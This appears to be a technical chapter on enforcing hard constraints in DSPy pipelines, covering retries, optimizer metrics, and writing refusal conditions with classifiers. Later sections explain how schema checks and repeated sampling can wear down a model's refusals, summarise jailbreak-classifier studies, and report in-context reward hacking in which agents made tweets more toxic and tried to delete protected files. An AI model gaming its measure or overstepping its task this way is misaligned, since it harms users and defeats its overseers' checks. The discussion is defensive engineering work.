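Suppose 20% of attempts break a rule and the check catches every violation. If each attempt fails independently, the share of requests with no good output after three attempts is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. For those requests, a program that fails open sends a bad output, and one that fails closed gives no answer. `TwoHopQA` writes two queries per run, so if it failed closed on each, about 1.6% of its runs would stop.

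Retries add few model calls when most outputs pass. At this violation rate, `BestOfN` with `N=3` makes 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 attempts on average, and `Refine` adds an average of 0.24 calls for advice. In the worst case, `Refine` with a model-judged check on a single call can need eight calls for one output: three for the attempts, three for the judge and two for advice.

The 0.8% figure is probably too optimistic, because the attempts share the same input and much of the same prompt. Some inputs are harder than others, and a question with four long names may lead to an overlong query on every attempt.

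Suppose that 5% of inputs always fail and that the overall rate on first attempts is still 20%. The other 95% of inputs must then fail at a rate q, where:

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.20, so q ≈ 0.158

After three attempts, the share that still fails is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%. That is nearly seven times the figure for independent attempts, and further retries barely help:

| Attempts allowed | Still failing if attempts are independent | Still failing if 5% of inputs always fail |
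|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 5.0% |

A developer can tell these cases apart from logs. If attempts are independent, first and second attempts both fail 20% of the time. If some inputs keep failing, about 37% of second attempts and 73% of third attempts fail. When the rate climbs like this, the developer should read those inputs and fix the cause, since a higher `N` would mostly add failed attempts.

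This arithmetic leaves out new information in the prompt, which can make later attempts more likely to pass. Even so, some failures do seem to persist through retries in practice. In Singhvi and colleagues' HotPotQA test, retries reduced the rate of failed suggestions from 33.8% to 12.0%. If the pipeline used the default limit of two retries, independent attempts would have left at most about 4%, even without help from the error messages.

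#### When the check misses violations

Retries can't correct a violation that the check doesn't catch. Suppose again that 20% of outputs break the rule, but the check misses a tenth of those violations and never flags a good output. On each attempt, the check accepts the 80% of outputs that are good and 2% that are bad, and the program retries the other 18%. The share of bad outputs among those that the check accepts is:

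0.02 ÷ (0.80 + 0.02) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 2.4%

Each new attempt produces good and bad outputs in the same proportions, so 2.4% of accepted outputs are bad however many retries the developer allows. A program that fails closed after three attempts sends out only accepted outputs. One that fails open also sends out an output in the roughly 0.6% of cases where the check caught a violation on all three attempts, so about 3.0% of its outputs are bad.

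For a violation rate v and a miss rate m, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is vm ÷ (1 − v + vm). If the check sometimes flags good outputs, this share rises slightly because fewer good outputs get through. With the judge error rates from *ShellBench* in the previous section and the same 20% violation rate, about 4.1% of accepted outputs would be bad. To get below that, the developer needs a better check or a model that breaks the rule less often.

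The calculation assumes that the check misses the same share of violations on every attempt. `Refine` may break that assumption when its advice leads the model to get around the check, as with the banned phrases. Suppose retries still break the rule 20% of the time, but the check now misses half of those violations. After three attempts, about 4.0% of accepted outputs would be bad, compared with 2.4% if the miss rate stayed constant. `BestOfN` may therefore be safer for a check that is easy to get around, even if it needs more attempts to find an output that passes.

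## Compiling a pipeline under constraints

Retries handle a violation after the model produces it. Compiling can make violations rarer, because the compiler can choose a prompt that leads the model to follow the rule. DSPy's 2023 method put constraints into the demonstrations. DSPy's current optimizers rely mainly on the metric, so a prompt that breaks a hard constraint can still be selected for its high average score.

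### Demonstrations that pass the checks

Singhvi and colleagues gave the assertions to the teacher as well, to keep bad queries out of the demonstrations. A failed check then makes the teacher retry, as it would at run time. If the teacher shortens an overlong query and then answers correctly, the optimizer saves the short query as a demonstration for `write_query`.

The paper describes the resulting demonstrations as guaranteed to follow the intermediate constraints. That should hold for `Assert`, since a run that uses up its retries stops before it produces an answer. The guarantee is less clear for `Suggest`, which logs a warning and continues. A run with an overlong query could still reach the right answer and become a demonstration, unless the optimizer also discards runs with warnings.

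The guarantee covers only the demonstrations. A student with four short queries in its prompt will probably write short queries too, but it can still write a long one. In the multi-hop experiment, a program compiled this way without checks of its own satisfied its suggestions only 71.6% of the time on new questions.

The second use of assertions is to save the teacher's failures as counterexamples, which are demonstrations that contain a rejected output, the developer's error message and the repaired output. Singhvi and colleagues expected the student to learn from both the mistake and the repair. They point out that a student compiled this way needs no retries, though the longer prompt adds a little processing to every call.

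#### Doing the same without assertions

In current DSPy, the metric can do the filtering. DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* describes an optional `trace` argument, a list of every model call in the run with its inputs and outputs. A metric can use it to be stricter when the optimizer is choosing demonstrations:

```python
def right_answer_short_queries(example, pred, trace=None):
    correct = right_answer(example, pred)
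    if trace is None:
        return correct
    queries = [out.query for _, _, out in trace if "query" in out]
    return correct and all(len(q) < 100 for q in queries)
```

This metric keeps runs with long queries out of the demonstrations, but it ignores query length when `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` compares programs. That optimizer builds many sets of demonstrations and scores the resulting programs on validation examples. During scoring, DSPy gives the metric only the example and the prediction, so `trace` is `None` and the length check doesn't run. Having `forward` return the queries as `pred.queries`, along with the answer, is safer because the metric can then check them every time.

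Some demonstrations also bypass the metric. According to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, the default settings allow up to four demonstrations from the teacher's runs and fill the remaining slots, up to 16 in total, with labeled examples straight from the training set. If those examples break a rule, the model will learn from the prompt to break it. The developer should run the checks over the training set before compiling.

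The same guide warns about metrics whose results vary from run to run, as a model judge's can. With such a metric, the optimizer keeps whichever runs happened to pass. If the judge misses a violation, the bad output becomes an example for the model to imitate, so the mistake can affect many later requests.

### The 2023 experiments

Singhvi and colleagues tested both uses on four tasks built from HotPotQA:

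- **MultiHopQA** answers a question after two searches, with checks for short and distinct queries.
- **LongFormQA** writes a paragraph with citations. Code checks that the citations appear often enough, and a model judges whether the cited passages support the text.
- **QuizGen** turns a question and its answer into a multiple-choice quiz. Code checks for valid JSON and for the correct answer among the choices, and a model judges whether the wrong choices are plausible.
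- **TweetGen** answers in a tweet that must contain the correct answer, have no hashtags, stay within 280 characters, be engaging and be faithful to its sources.

All four ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 0.7. The team used only questions labeled hard in HotPotQA, with 300 for training, 300 for validation and 500 for testing. The teacher and student used the same model, so the student could not gain by copying a stronger one. For QuizGen and TweetGen, the main experiment's instructions listed the requirements under every strategy, including those without assertions, which makes the comparison fairer.

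The five strategies differ in whether the team compiled the program and where the assertions ran. These are the main results on the test set, in percent:

| Strategy | MultiHopQA: suggestions passed | MultiHopQA: correct answers | LongFormQA: faithful citations | QuizGen: validity | TweetGen: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compiling, no assertions | 66.2 | 41.6 | 78.8 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Retries at run time only | 88.0 | 43.0 | 90.8 | 70.5 | 30.6 |
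| Plain compiling | 63.4 | 40.4 | 79.6 | 81.7 | 32.8 |
| Compiling with assertions on the teacher | 71.6 | 46.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 42.9 |
| Assertions on the teacher and at run time | 91.6 | 45.4 | 91.8 | 87.2 | 45.0 |

Ordinary demonstrations produced most of the rise in valid quizzes that the paper highlights, from 30.5% to 87.2%, since compiling without any assertions already reached 81.7%. Adding assertions to the teacher lowered the share slightly, to 80.5%, and only combining this with run-time retries did better than plain compiling. Demonstrations also raised the share of quizzes in valid JSON from 37.6% to 100%, whereas retries alone reached 98.8%.

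The validity figure is also an average score, not the percentage of quizzes that are valid. A quiz scores zero if it has invalid JSON or lacks the correct answer. Otherwise it scores the average of the three checks, so a quiz whose only fault is implausible wrong choices still gets two-thirds of a point. With the full combination, every quiz was valid JSON and 94.6% contained the correct answer, compared with 92.8% after plain compiling.

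Assertions helped more clearly on MultiHopQA, mostly through retries. Retries alone raised the share of suggestions passed from 66.2% to 88.0%, and switching everything on raised it to 91.6%. Assertions on the teacher added about eight percentage points over plain compiling. That experiment used filtered demonstrations and counterexamples together, so their effects can't be separated.

Following the rules more often did not always improve results on the task. In LongFormQA, faithful citations rose from 78.8% to 91.8%, while the share of paragraphs that contained the correct answer fell from 60.2% to 55.4%. The paper gives no margins of error, but with 500 test questions, that drop could be due to chance, and so could the rise in MultiHopQA's correct answers from 41.6% to 45.4%.

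Every program printed in the paper uses `Suggest`, and the description of the strategies also specifically mentions it. The experiments therefore show how often a soft constraint held, but not what happens to a pipeline under `Assert`. In the best MultiHopQA setting, 8.4% of suggestions still failed. If that figure counts whole runs, `Assert` would have left about one question in 12 without an answer. A stricter teacher would also have produced fewer demonstrations, and the effect of this on the student is unknown.

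### Conflicting constraints in TweetGen

TweetGen's checks conflicted during compiling as well as in retries. The paper reports the task with two starting instructions. The full instruction names the requirements, including that the tweet should be engaging and have no hashtags. The short one asks only for a tweet that answers the question effectively. These are the percentages of test tweets that passed two of the checks:

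| Strategy | No hashtags (full instruction) | Engaging (full instruction) | No hashtags (short instruction) | Engaging (short instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compiling, no assertions | 19.8 | 32.2 | 3.0 | 36.4 |
| Retries at run time only | 67.6 | 36.4 | 49.6 | 41.0 |
| Plain compiling | 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 46.6 |
| Compiling with assertions on the teacher | 95.0 | 73.0 | 97.4 | 2.6 |
| Assertions on the teacher and at run time | 96.2 | 85.0 | 41.0 | 60.2 |

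With the full instruction, plain compiling removed every hashtag, but the judge found only 2.0% of the tweets engaging. Adding assertions on the teacher raised that to 73.0%, with 95.0% of the tweets free of hashtags. With the short instruction, the same method left 97.4% free of hashtags but only 2.6% engaging, almost the same failure as plain compiling with the full instruction.

Singhvi and colleagues describe a surprising decrease in engagement when they compiled with assertions. This fits the figures for the short instruction, but engagement rose sharply with the full one. They read the affected tweets and found them short and therefore less engaging. They suspected the cause was a vague retry message or, again, a conflict between checks.

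The two requirements are compatible, though. In the best setting with the full instruction, 96.2% of tweets had no hashtags and 85.0% were engaging, so at least 81.2% met both requirements (96.2 + 85.0 − 100). The difficulty seems to lie in the search, probably because the optimizer sometimes chose demonstrations that were all flat statements without hashtags, and the student copied the flat style as well as the lack of hashtags.

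The validation scores are close to the test scores, so the choice of test questions doesn't explain the gap between 73.0% and 2.6%. But the paper doesn't report repeated compilations, and another run might have selected different demonstrations. One success with the full instruction is therefore weak evidence that assertions reliably resolve such conflicts.

The separate pass rates also don't show how many tweets met every requirement. Even in the best setting, only 49.2% of the tweets contained the correct answer, so more than half broke at least one rule. One tweet in the paper's appendix is engaging and has no hashtags, but it names Enterprise as a member of a car-rental association when the correct answer was Budget. A developer with several hard constraints should therefore record the share of outputs that pass all of them, as well as the rate for each.

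The same kind of model judge that decided whether a tweet needed a retry also scored the final tweets for engagement. The 85.0% is the share that the judge approved, so some of the gain may come from tweets that suit the judge without being more engaging to people.

### How constraints enter current optimizers

Without `Assert` and `Suggest`, a developer brings a constraint into compiling mainly through the metric. DSPy's main prompt optimizers use the metric in different ways:

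| Optimizer | What it changes | How a constraint affects the search |
|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and demonstrations | The score filters demonstrations and ranks combinations |
| SIMBA | Adds rules or demonstrations | The score separates better runs from worse ones |
| GEPA | Instructions | The score ranks candidates, and written feedback guides the rewriting |

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimizer for pipelines with several model calls. MIPROv2 is its successor. The optimizer first collects demonstrations from runs that score well. A language model then proposes instructions based on the program and its data. Trying every combination of instructions and demonstrations would take too many calls, so the optimizer tests some on small batches of examples and fits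 a statistical model to predict how well the others would score. In the 2024 tests, MIPRO beat its baselines on five of seven programs, by up to 13% in accuracy.

DSPy's *Optimizers* describes MIPROv2 as treating the metric as a black box that returns a number. If a metric gives zero for an overlong query, MIPROv2 receives the candidate's low score but not the reason for it. It can still find an instruction that mentions length, or pick demonstrations with short queries, but only by trying candidates and comparing their scores.

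SIMBA improves a program in small steps. It selects training examples on which the program sometimes does well and sometimes badly. In DSPy's source code, it can then either add a successful run as a demonstration or have a model write a rule for the prompt, such as "Keep search queries short" for a length limit. SIMBA needs a run that passed to compare with one that failed, so it learns little from an example that fails every time.

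The documentation is inconsistent about whether SIMBA also uses written feedback. The guide to metrics says only GEPA uses it, but the release notes for DSPy 3.0.0 describe SIMBA as learning from custom feedback. Developers who rely on this feedback should check whether SIMBA's rules reflect it.

#### Written feedback in GEPA

*GEPA* (2025) is based on the idea that a model can learn more from a written account of a failure than from a score. It reports beating MIPROv2 by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. These are average scores, so they don't show how many outputs would break a hard constraint.

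For each new candidate, according to DSPy's reference page, the optimizer does the following:

1. Choose an existing candidate at random from those that have the best score on at least one validation example. This group is the Pareto frontier.
2. Run that candidate on a small batch of training examples, three by default, and collect the scores and written feedback.
3. Have a model read the runs and feedback and write a new instruction for one of the program's calls.
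4. Run the new candidate on the batch. If it scores better than the old one, score it on the validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

A metric for `TwoHopQA` can return the check's result in words as well as in the score:

```python
def answer_with_feedback(gold, pred, trace=None,
                         pred_name=None, pred_trace=None):
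    too_long = [q for q in pred.queries if len(q) >= 100]
    if too_long:
        return dspy.Prediction(score=0.0, feedback=
            f"Queries must stay under 100 characters: {too_long}")
    correct = right_answer(gold, pred)
    return dspy.Prediction(score=float(correct), feedback=
        "Correct." if correct else "The answer was wrong.")
```

The feedback works much like the message in `Suggest`, but it leads to a permanent change in the instruction instead of a single retry. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* uses the same approach for haiku, with a metric that penalizes a poem for repeating the input season word for word. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* explains that if a metric returns only a number, the model that writes the instructions receives just a generic line with the score.

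GEPA uses feedback only in step 3, when it writes the new instruction. It chooses which candidates to keep and which one to return by score alone. Strong wording in the feedback, such as "This rule is absolute", may therefore produce a better instruction, but it gives the rule no extra weight when GEPA selects candidates.

Rare violations also produce little feedback. If a candidate breaks a rule on 5% of inputs, a random batch of three contains a violation only about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). In the other batches, GEPA gets no evidence that the candidate breaks the rule, and a new instruction that drops the rule may look like an improvement. Adding training inputs that are likely to trigger violations makes them appear in more batches.

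The violation must also lower the score. By default, GEPA skips examples with perfect scores when it looks for something to fix, so a warning that comes with a score of 1.0 may never reach the model.

### When the average overrides a hard rule

A natural way to put a hard constraint into a metric is to give zero to every output that breaks it. Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* describes doing this for a model that rates how relevant a document is to a search, where a reply with broken JSON counts as fully incorrect. QuizGen's validity score works the same way. The rule seems strict because no violating output can earn points.

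But the optimizer chooses between prompts, and it compares them by their averages. Suppose it has two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that break the rule | 0% | 5% |
| Average score on the other outputs | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average score on all outputs | 0.80 | 0.855 |

Candidate B's average is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855, so B wins because its better answers on most inputs outweigh the zeros. The hard rule for each output therefore acts only as a soft penalty on the prompt's average score.

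B would keep winning at much higher violation rates. If it breaks the rule at a rate v, its average is 0.90 × (1 − v), which stays above A's 0.80 as long as:

v < 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 11.1%

With 200 validation examples, B could break the rule 22 times and still beat a candidate that never broke it. That may be a reasonable trade for a limit on query length, but if the rule forbids revealing home addresses, the optimizer would choose a prompt that reveals them.

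None of the three optimizers avoids this by default. According to its documentation, GEPA separates exploring from selecting, and it selects by average score. `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` also keeps the program with the highest average score, as the source code on DSPy's reference page shows. Raising an exception in the metric doesn't help either, because DSPy gives that example a score of zero by default and continues.

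A larger penalty can change which candidate wins. If each violation scores −P instead of zero, B's average becomes 0.855 − 0.05P, and A wins once P exceeds 1.1. If B breaks the rule only 1% of the time, P has to exceed 9.1. No fixed penalty works for every violation rate, but on a validation set of n examples with ordinary scores between 0 and 1, a penalty of n is always enough. With 200 examples and a penalty of 200, a candidate with a single violation can't average above zero.

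That approach can fail when the optimizer also uses the metric to filter demonstrations. Unless the developer sets `metric_threshold`, `BootstrapFewShot` converts the score to true or false, and Python treats every number except zero as true. A run that broke the rule and scored −200 would therefore pass the filter and become a demonstration.

### Rejecting candidates before comparing scores

A more direct repair is for the developer to reject every candidate that breaks the hard constraint, then compare the scores of the rest. In the example, the developer rejects B for its violations and selects A, which scores 0.80.

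GEPA keeps all its candidates when the developer sets `track_stats=True`, so this selection can run after the search:

```python
def breaks_rule(program, examples):
    for example in examples:
        pred = program(**example.inputs())
        if any(len(q) >= 100 for q in pred.queries):
            return True
    return False

results = compiled.detailed_results
ranked = sorted(
    zip(results.val_aggregate_scores, results.candidates),
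    key=lambda pair: pair[0], reverse=True)

chosen = next((program for _, program in ranked
               if not breaks_rule(program, gate_examples)), None)
```

The code goes through the candidates from the highest average to the lowest and takes the first one with no violations. `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` stores a similar ranked list under `candidate_programs`. Both optimizers also save the score for each example, but a zero could mean a wrong answer or an overlong query. Running the check separately distinguishes the two.

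`gate_examples` should be separate from the training set. If the developer supplies no validation set, both optimizers reuse the training examples for validation, and a prompt may follow the rule more reliably on those examples than on new inputs. Even with 300 new examples, a candidate that breaks the rule once in 100 requests has about a 5% chance of showing no violations (0.99³⁰⁰). The chance that at least one such candidate shows no violations grows as more are tested, so the chosen program needs a final measurement on fresh examples.

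If every candidate breaks the rule, `chosen` is `None`, and the developer should keep the old program if it passes the same test. The search may have failed because the metric's feedback contained too little information about the violations. Clearer feedback and more training inputs that provoke violations can help a second search. The developer has to repeat the test afterward, since a rewritten prompt may cause the program to break a rule it used to follow.

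This procedure suits checks in code, which should give the same verdict every time. If a model judge wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, the procedure would reject a fully compliant candidate about 95% of the time on 300 examples. For a model-judged hard constraint, a person has to read the flagged outputs before the developer rejects the candidate, so `breaks_rule` would have to collect all of them instead of stopping at the first.

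Only hard constraints belong in this test. A preference for shorter queries can stay in the average, where the optimizer can trade it against better answers. TweetGen's engagement check also suits the average, because an occasional dull tweet does little harm. If a developer put all five of TweetGen's checks in the test, probably no candidate would pass.

A reliable run-time check can change which candidate is better. If the deployed program blocks every output that breaks the rule, the 5% of requests on which candidate B breaks it get no answer. The zero in the metric then represents a missing answer, which a developer may well accept in return for better answers elsewhere, so B could be the right choice. If the check misses some violations or fails open, B's violations can still reach users, and the developer should reject B before comparing averages.

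## Writing a refusal condition as a constraint

A developer who followed the procedure in the previous section would reject any candidate prompt that led the system to reveal a private person's home address. But a prompt that made the system refuse every request would pass this test, because the system would reveal no addresses. A refusal condition therefore also has to state when the system must not refuse.

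### Two rules instead of one

Two functions are enough to state the condition precisely. The request classifier h(x) takes a request x and returns true if the system should decline it. The refusal detector r(y) takes an output y and returns true if it is a refusal. The condition then consists of two rules:

1. If h(x) is true, r(y) must be true.
2. If h(x) is false, r(y) must be false.

| | The program refuses | The program answers |
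|---|---|---|
| h flags the request | Correct | Breaks rule 1 |
| h doesn't flag the request | Breaks rule 2 (over-refusal) | Correct |

A program that refuses everything satisfies rule 1, because it never answers a request that h flags, but it breaks rule 2 on every request that h doesn't flag. A program that answers everything satisfies rule 2 but breaks rule 1 on every flagged request. Only a program that refuses exactly the flagged requests satisfies both rules.

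Both rules refer to h, which only estimates whether a request is harmful. A program can follow both rules and still answer a harmful request that h missed.

A typed refusal, which is an output field that marks the reply as a refusal, is easier to detect than a refusal in free text. In DSPy-style code, the shared parts look like this:

```python
from typing import Literal

class Desk(dspy.Signature):
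    """Answer the request, or refuse it."""
    request: str = dspy.InputField()
    kind: Literal["answer", "refusal"] = dspy.OutputField()
    text: str = dspy.OutputField()

screen = dspy.Predict(dspy.Signature(
    "request -> verdict: Literal['harmful', 'harmless']",
    "Decide whether the request seeks a private person's home address."))

def h(request):
    return screen(request=request).verdict == "harmful"

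def r(pred):
    return pred.kind == "refusal"

def refusal():
    return dspy.Prediction(kind="refusal",
                           text="I can't help with that request.")
```

The classifier's signature follows a pattern in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which uses DSPy to label text as "unsafe" or "safe". The detector r now compares two strings, but the model can still fill in `kind` wrongly, for example by putting "answer" there and then declining in `text`.

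### Three ways to build it

#### A branch before the model call

A module's `forward` method can return before it calls the model:

```python
class GuardedDesk(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.answer = dspy.Predict(Desk)

    def forward(self, request):
        if h(request):
            return refusal()
        return self.answer(request=request)
```

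This enforces rule 1 exactly. When h returns true, the program returns a fixed refusal and never sends the request to the answering model, so nothing in the request can make that model comply. If h raises an exception, the program stops without answering.

The branch guarantees refusal only for requests that h flags, but the developer wants harmful requests refused. If h flags 90% of harmful requests, the branch refuses 90% of them. A request can also contain text that causes h to classify it as harmless, and the branch will then let it through while working as written. The assurance level for refusing flagged requests is therefore capability-bound, but for refusing harmful requests it is no stronger than that of a model-judged check.

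The branch doesn't enforce rule 2, because the answering model can still refuse a request that h has passed. Retrying those refusals could enforce the rule, but it would probably be a mistake, because h misses some harmful requests and the answering model's refusal is the last protection against them. Rule 1 can be a hard constraint at run time, but rule 2 works better as a metric for the developer to improve on labeled examples.

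#### A check after the call

The program can also let the model reply first and then decide whether to release the reply. Only `forward` changes:

```python
    def forward(self, request):
        pred = self.answer(request=request)
        if r(pred) or h(request):
            return refusal()
        return pred
```

A failed check here needs no retry, because the correct output for a flagged request is already known to be the fixed refusal. An overlong search query, by contrast, has to be rewritten. The code also replaces the text of the model's own refusals, because a model could mark its reply as a refusal and still include the address.

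With the same h, this version is just as accurate as the branch, but it generates an answer that it may discard, and the harmful text may remain in the logs. Its advantage is that the reply is available to check. A question about where to send a former teacher a birthday card may not look like a request for a private address, yet the reply could contain one. A second classifier that takes both the request and the reply as input could catch this.

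*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a DSPy program with a similar structure. One module writes an answer, another is meant to judge whether the answer is faithful to the retrieved passages, and a `dspy.Assert` follows. `Assert` is deprecated, so anyone who copies the program has to replace it.

#### A term in the metric

The third version puts the condition into the metric. The examples need a label, `harmful`, which takes the place of h:

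```python
def desk_metric(example, pred, trace=None):
    if example.harmful:
        return float(r(pred))
    if r(pred):
        return 0.0
    return score_answer(example, pred)
```

Here `score_answer` is whatever function scores ordinary answers from 0 to 1. The metric covers both rules, since it gives zero for answering a harmful request and for refusing a harmless one. But it enforces neither on live traffic, and the mix of examples can decide which prompt wins. These three prompts illustrate the problem:

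| Prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average score on the harmless requests it answers | Metric if 1% of examples are harmful | Metric if 50% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 0% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.812 | 0.410 |
| Refuses selectively | 90% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.801 | 0.850 |
| Refuses too often | 100% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.723 | 0.860 |

Most developers would want the selective prompt, but it doesn't score highest under either mix. With few harmful examples, a prompt that fails to refuse wins because its answers are slightly better. With many, the highest score goes to a prompt that would turn away a tenth of ordinary users. A better method, as in the previous section, is to set a minimum refusal rate for harmful examples and a maximum for harmless ones, and reject candidates that miss either limit before comparing scores.

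#### Combining them

| | Branch before the call | Check after the call | Term in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | On every request | On every reply | Only during compiling |
| Rule 1 | Always holds | Always holds | Becomes more likely |
| Rule 2 | Not enforced | Not enforced | Becomes more likely |
| What it can examine | The request | The request and the reply | Labeled examples |
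| Added cost at run time | One classifier call, but flagged requests need no answer | One classifier call, unless the model refuses | None |

A program can use all three, but if the branch is in place during compiling, flagged examples never reach `answer`, so those runs can't supply demonstrations of how to refuse. The compiled prompt may then be worse at refusing the harmful requests that h misses. The developer can avoid this by compiling `answer` alone with `desk_metric` and adding the branch afterward.

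A developer can also compile the classifier separately. DSPy's documentation describes optimizing a sub-module by itself and placing it in a larger program, where a later optimizer run leaves it unchanged. The branch should stay outside any `Flex` module because the optimizer can rewrite that module's control flow. In one of DSPy's examples, the metric for a `Flex` module subtracts points for extra model calls, and a metric like that could favor a version without the classifier.

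### When harmful requests are rare

Like a model judge, a request classifier with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms. Consider 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier h catches 90% of the harmful requests and also flags 2% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

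Ten harmful requests pass, and the program refuses 198 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 90 ÷ 288, or about 31%. For precision to reach 50%, h could flag at most 90 of the 9,900 harmless requests, or 0.9%.

Accuracy is a poor metric for such a classifier. This h classifies 97.9% of the 10,000 requests correctly, but a classifier that flagged nothing would be correct on about 99%. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) describes a project that uses DSPy to optimize a true-or-false classifier for queries about a forbidden topic, such as dangerous cybersecurity content, and gives accuracy as an example metric. Accuracy works if about half of the examples are harmful. On examples that match live traffic, the optimizer could select a prompt that almost never flags anything.

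Test sets with many harmful examples make precision look better than it will be in use. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) compiled a DSPy classifier for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their dataset had 666 jailbreaks among 6,142 prompts, and they balanced it before drawing 50 prompts for training and 60 for development. On 50 test prompts, the compiled classifier had a recall of 100% (it caught every jailbreak) and a precision of 86.4%. The model provider's content filter had blocked six of the 50.

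The published percentages are consistent with a test in which the classifier caught all 19 jailbreaks and flagged three of 25 harmless prompts. If those rates carried over to the 10,000 requests above, the classifier would catch all 100 harmful requests but refuse about 1,190 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. The sample is too small for a reliable forecast, though. A classifier that misses 15% of jailbreaks would still have almost a 5% chance of catching all 19.

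Lemos and colleagues used recall as the metric for compiling. Recall covers only rule 1, and a classifier that flags every request gets a perfect score. They compared their program with a hand-written prompt that also had perfect recall, but 72.4% precision. (The accuracy they give for that prompt, 59%, doesn't fit these figures, since accuracy can't be lower than precision when recall is perfect.) The compiled program did better on harmless prompts, but recall doesn't measure that, so another compilation might not bring the same improvement.

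A provider's filter can also get in the way of compiling refusal rules, because the training examples have to include harmful requests. Microsoft Azure's filter blocked most of the requests during optimization, so the team had to give up on optimizing the instruction and chose only the demonstrations. They also note that the high recall is partly due to the filter, which removed some of the real jailbreaks from the test.

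A second classifier can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. If two classifiers each had the error rates of h and made their mistakes independently, refusing only when both flagged a request would catch 81 harmful requests and refuse about four harmless ones. Refusing when either flagged it would catch 99 harmful requests and refuse about 392 harmless ones. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same unusual requests, so the benefit would be smaller. *CorrectGuard* (2026) studies a related second stage, including a DSPy-compiled prompt that takes a user's message and a guardrail's verdict on it, and predicts whether the verdict is correct.

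### How ordinary constraints work against refusal

Checks unrelated to safety can undo a refusal. If a rule requires every output to contain an answer, or to match a schema with no place for a refusal, "I can't help with that request" fails the check. The program then retries the call and prompts the model to repair the output.

One of DSPy's examples for `BestOfN` and `Refine` has a reward function that returns 1.0 only if the answer is a single word, so a refusal in a full sentence scores zero. `Refine` would then probably advise the model to give a one-word answer on the next attempt. With `Assert` or `Suggest`, the developer's message would have had a similar effect.

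`BestOfN` gives no advice, but repeated sampling can be enough. If a model refuses a request with probability ρ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts complies is:

1 − ρᴺ

A model that refuses 90% of the time has a 27% chance of complying at least once in three attempts. Another of DSPy's examples allows 50 attempts at a summary of about 75 words, and only summaries of 63 to 87 words can reach its threshold. An eight-word refusal scores 0.46, so the module would keep sampling until a compliant summary had the right length. The same model has a 99.5% chance of complying at least once in 50 attempts. These attempts aren't fully independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time, but a check that rejects refusals can only make compliance more likely.

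Compiling can also reduce refusals. If the metric scores refusals as zero, the optimizer won't save them as demonstrations, and GEPA's feedback may describe a correct refusal as a wrong answer. The optimizer can then select a prompt that leads to fewer refusals, even if no one intended this. Constrained decoding has the most direct effect because it can make refusal impossible. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that output formats without a refusal option weaken refusal. Adding the option helped several of the strongest models, though the benefit varied across models.

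The remedy is a typed refusal that every check accepts. For the one-word rule:

```python
def one_word_or_refusal(args, pred):
    if r(pred):
        return 1.0
    return 1.0 if len(pred.text.split()) == 1 else 0.0
```

Every check in the pipeline needs the same first lines, as does any later code that uses the output. For example, if `TwoHopQA` could refuse when writing a search query, the loop would have to stop instead of sending the refusal to the search engine.

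The exemption also creates a loophole, because refusing is now an easy way to pass every check. `Refine` might generate advice to refuse a difficult but harmless request, and `BestOfN` will accept any refusal the model produces. Accepting refusals only when h flags the request would close the loophole, but the program would then also retry when the model correctly refuses a harmful request that h missed.

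For a rule about serious harm, it is therefore probably better to accept every refusal at run time and control over-refusal elsewhere. The metric can score a refusal as zero when the example is labeled harmless, as `desk_metric` does, and the developer can track how often the deployed program refuses requests that h didn't flag. If that rate rises after a new check is added, the check is a likely cause.

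### Feedback loops and generated constraints

Repeated feedback can lead a model to behave unsafely even when the request is harmless. Alexander Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking in 2024. As a model works toward a measurable goal over several rounds, its outputs improve by that measure but also cause side effects that nobody asked for. In their tests, a GPT-4 agent that revised tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

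Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, tested whether errors make this worse. Their agents used simulated tools, and the team varied the maximum number of simulated errors per run. These are the shares of runs in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved unsafely without any added protection:

| Maximum errors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 32% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 8% | 6% |

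For GPT-3.5, unsafe behavior more than tripled and then fell. Wan and colleagues suggest that with frequent errors the agent gave up before it could do any harm. GPT-4 showed no such rise and often stopped early when it couldn't complete the task safely. Judging by the percentages, each cell had about 50 runs, so the small differences mean little, but the jump to 32% is harder to explain by chance. A failed check is a signal similar to an error, so these results give some reason to keep retry limits low in pipelines that take actions. However, the experiments used older models and didn't test constraint checks directly.

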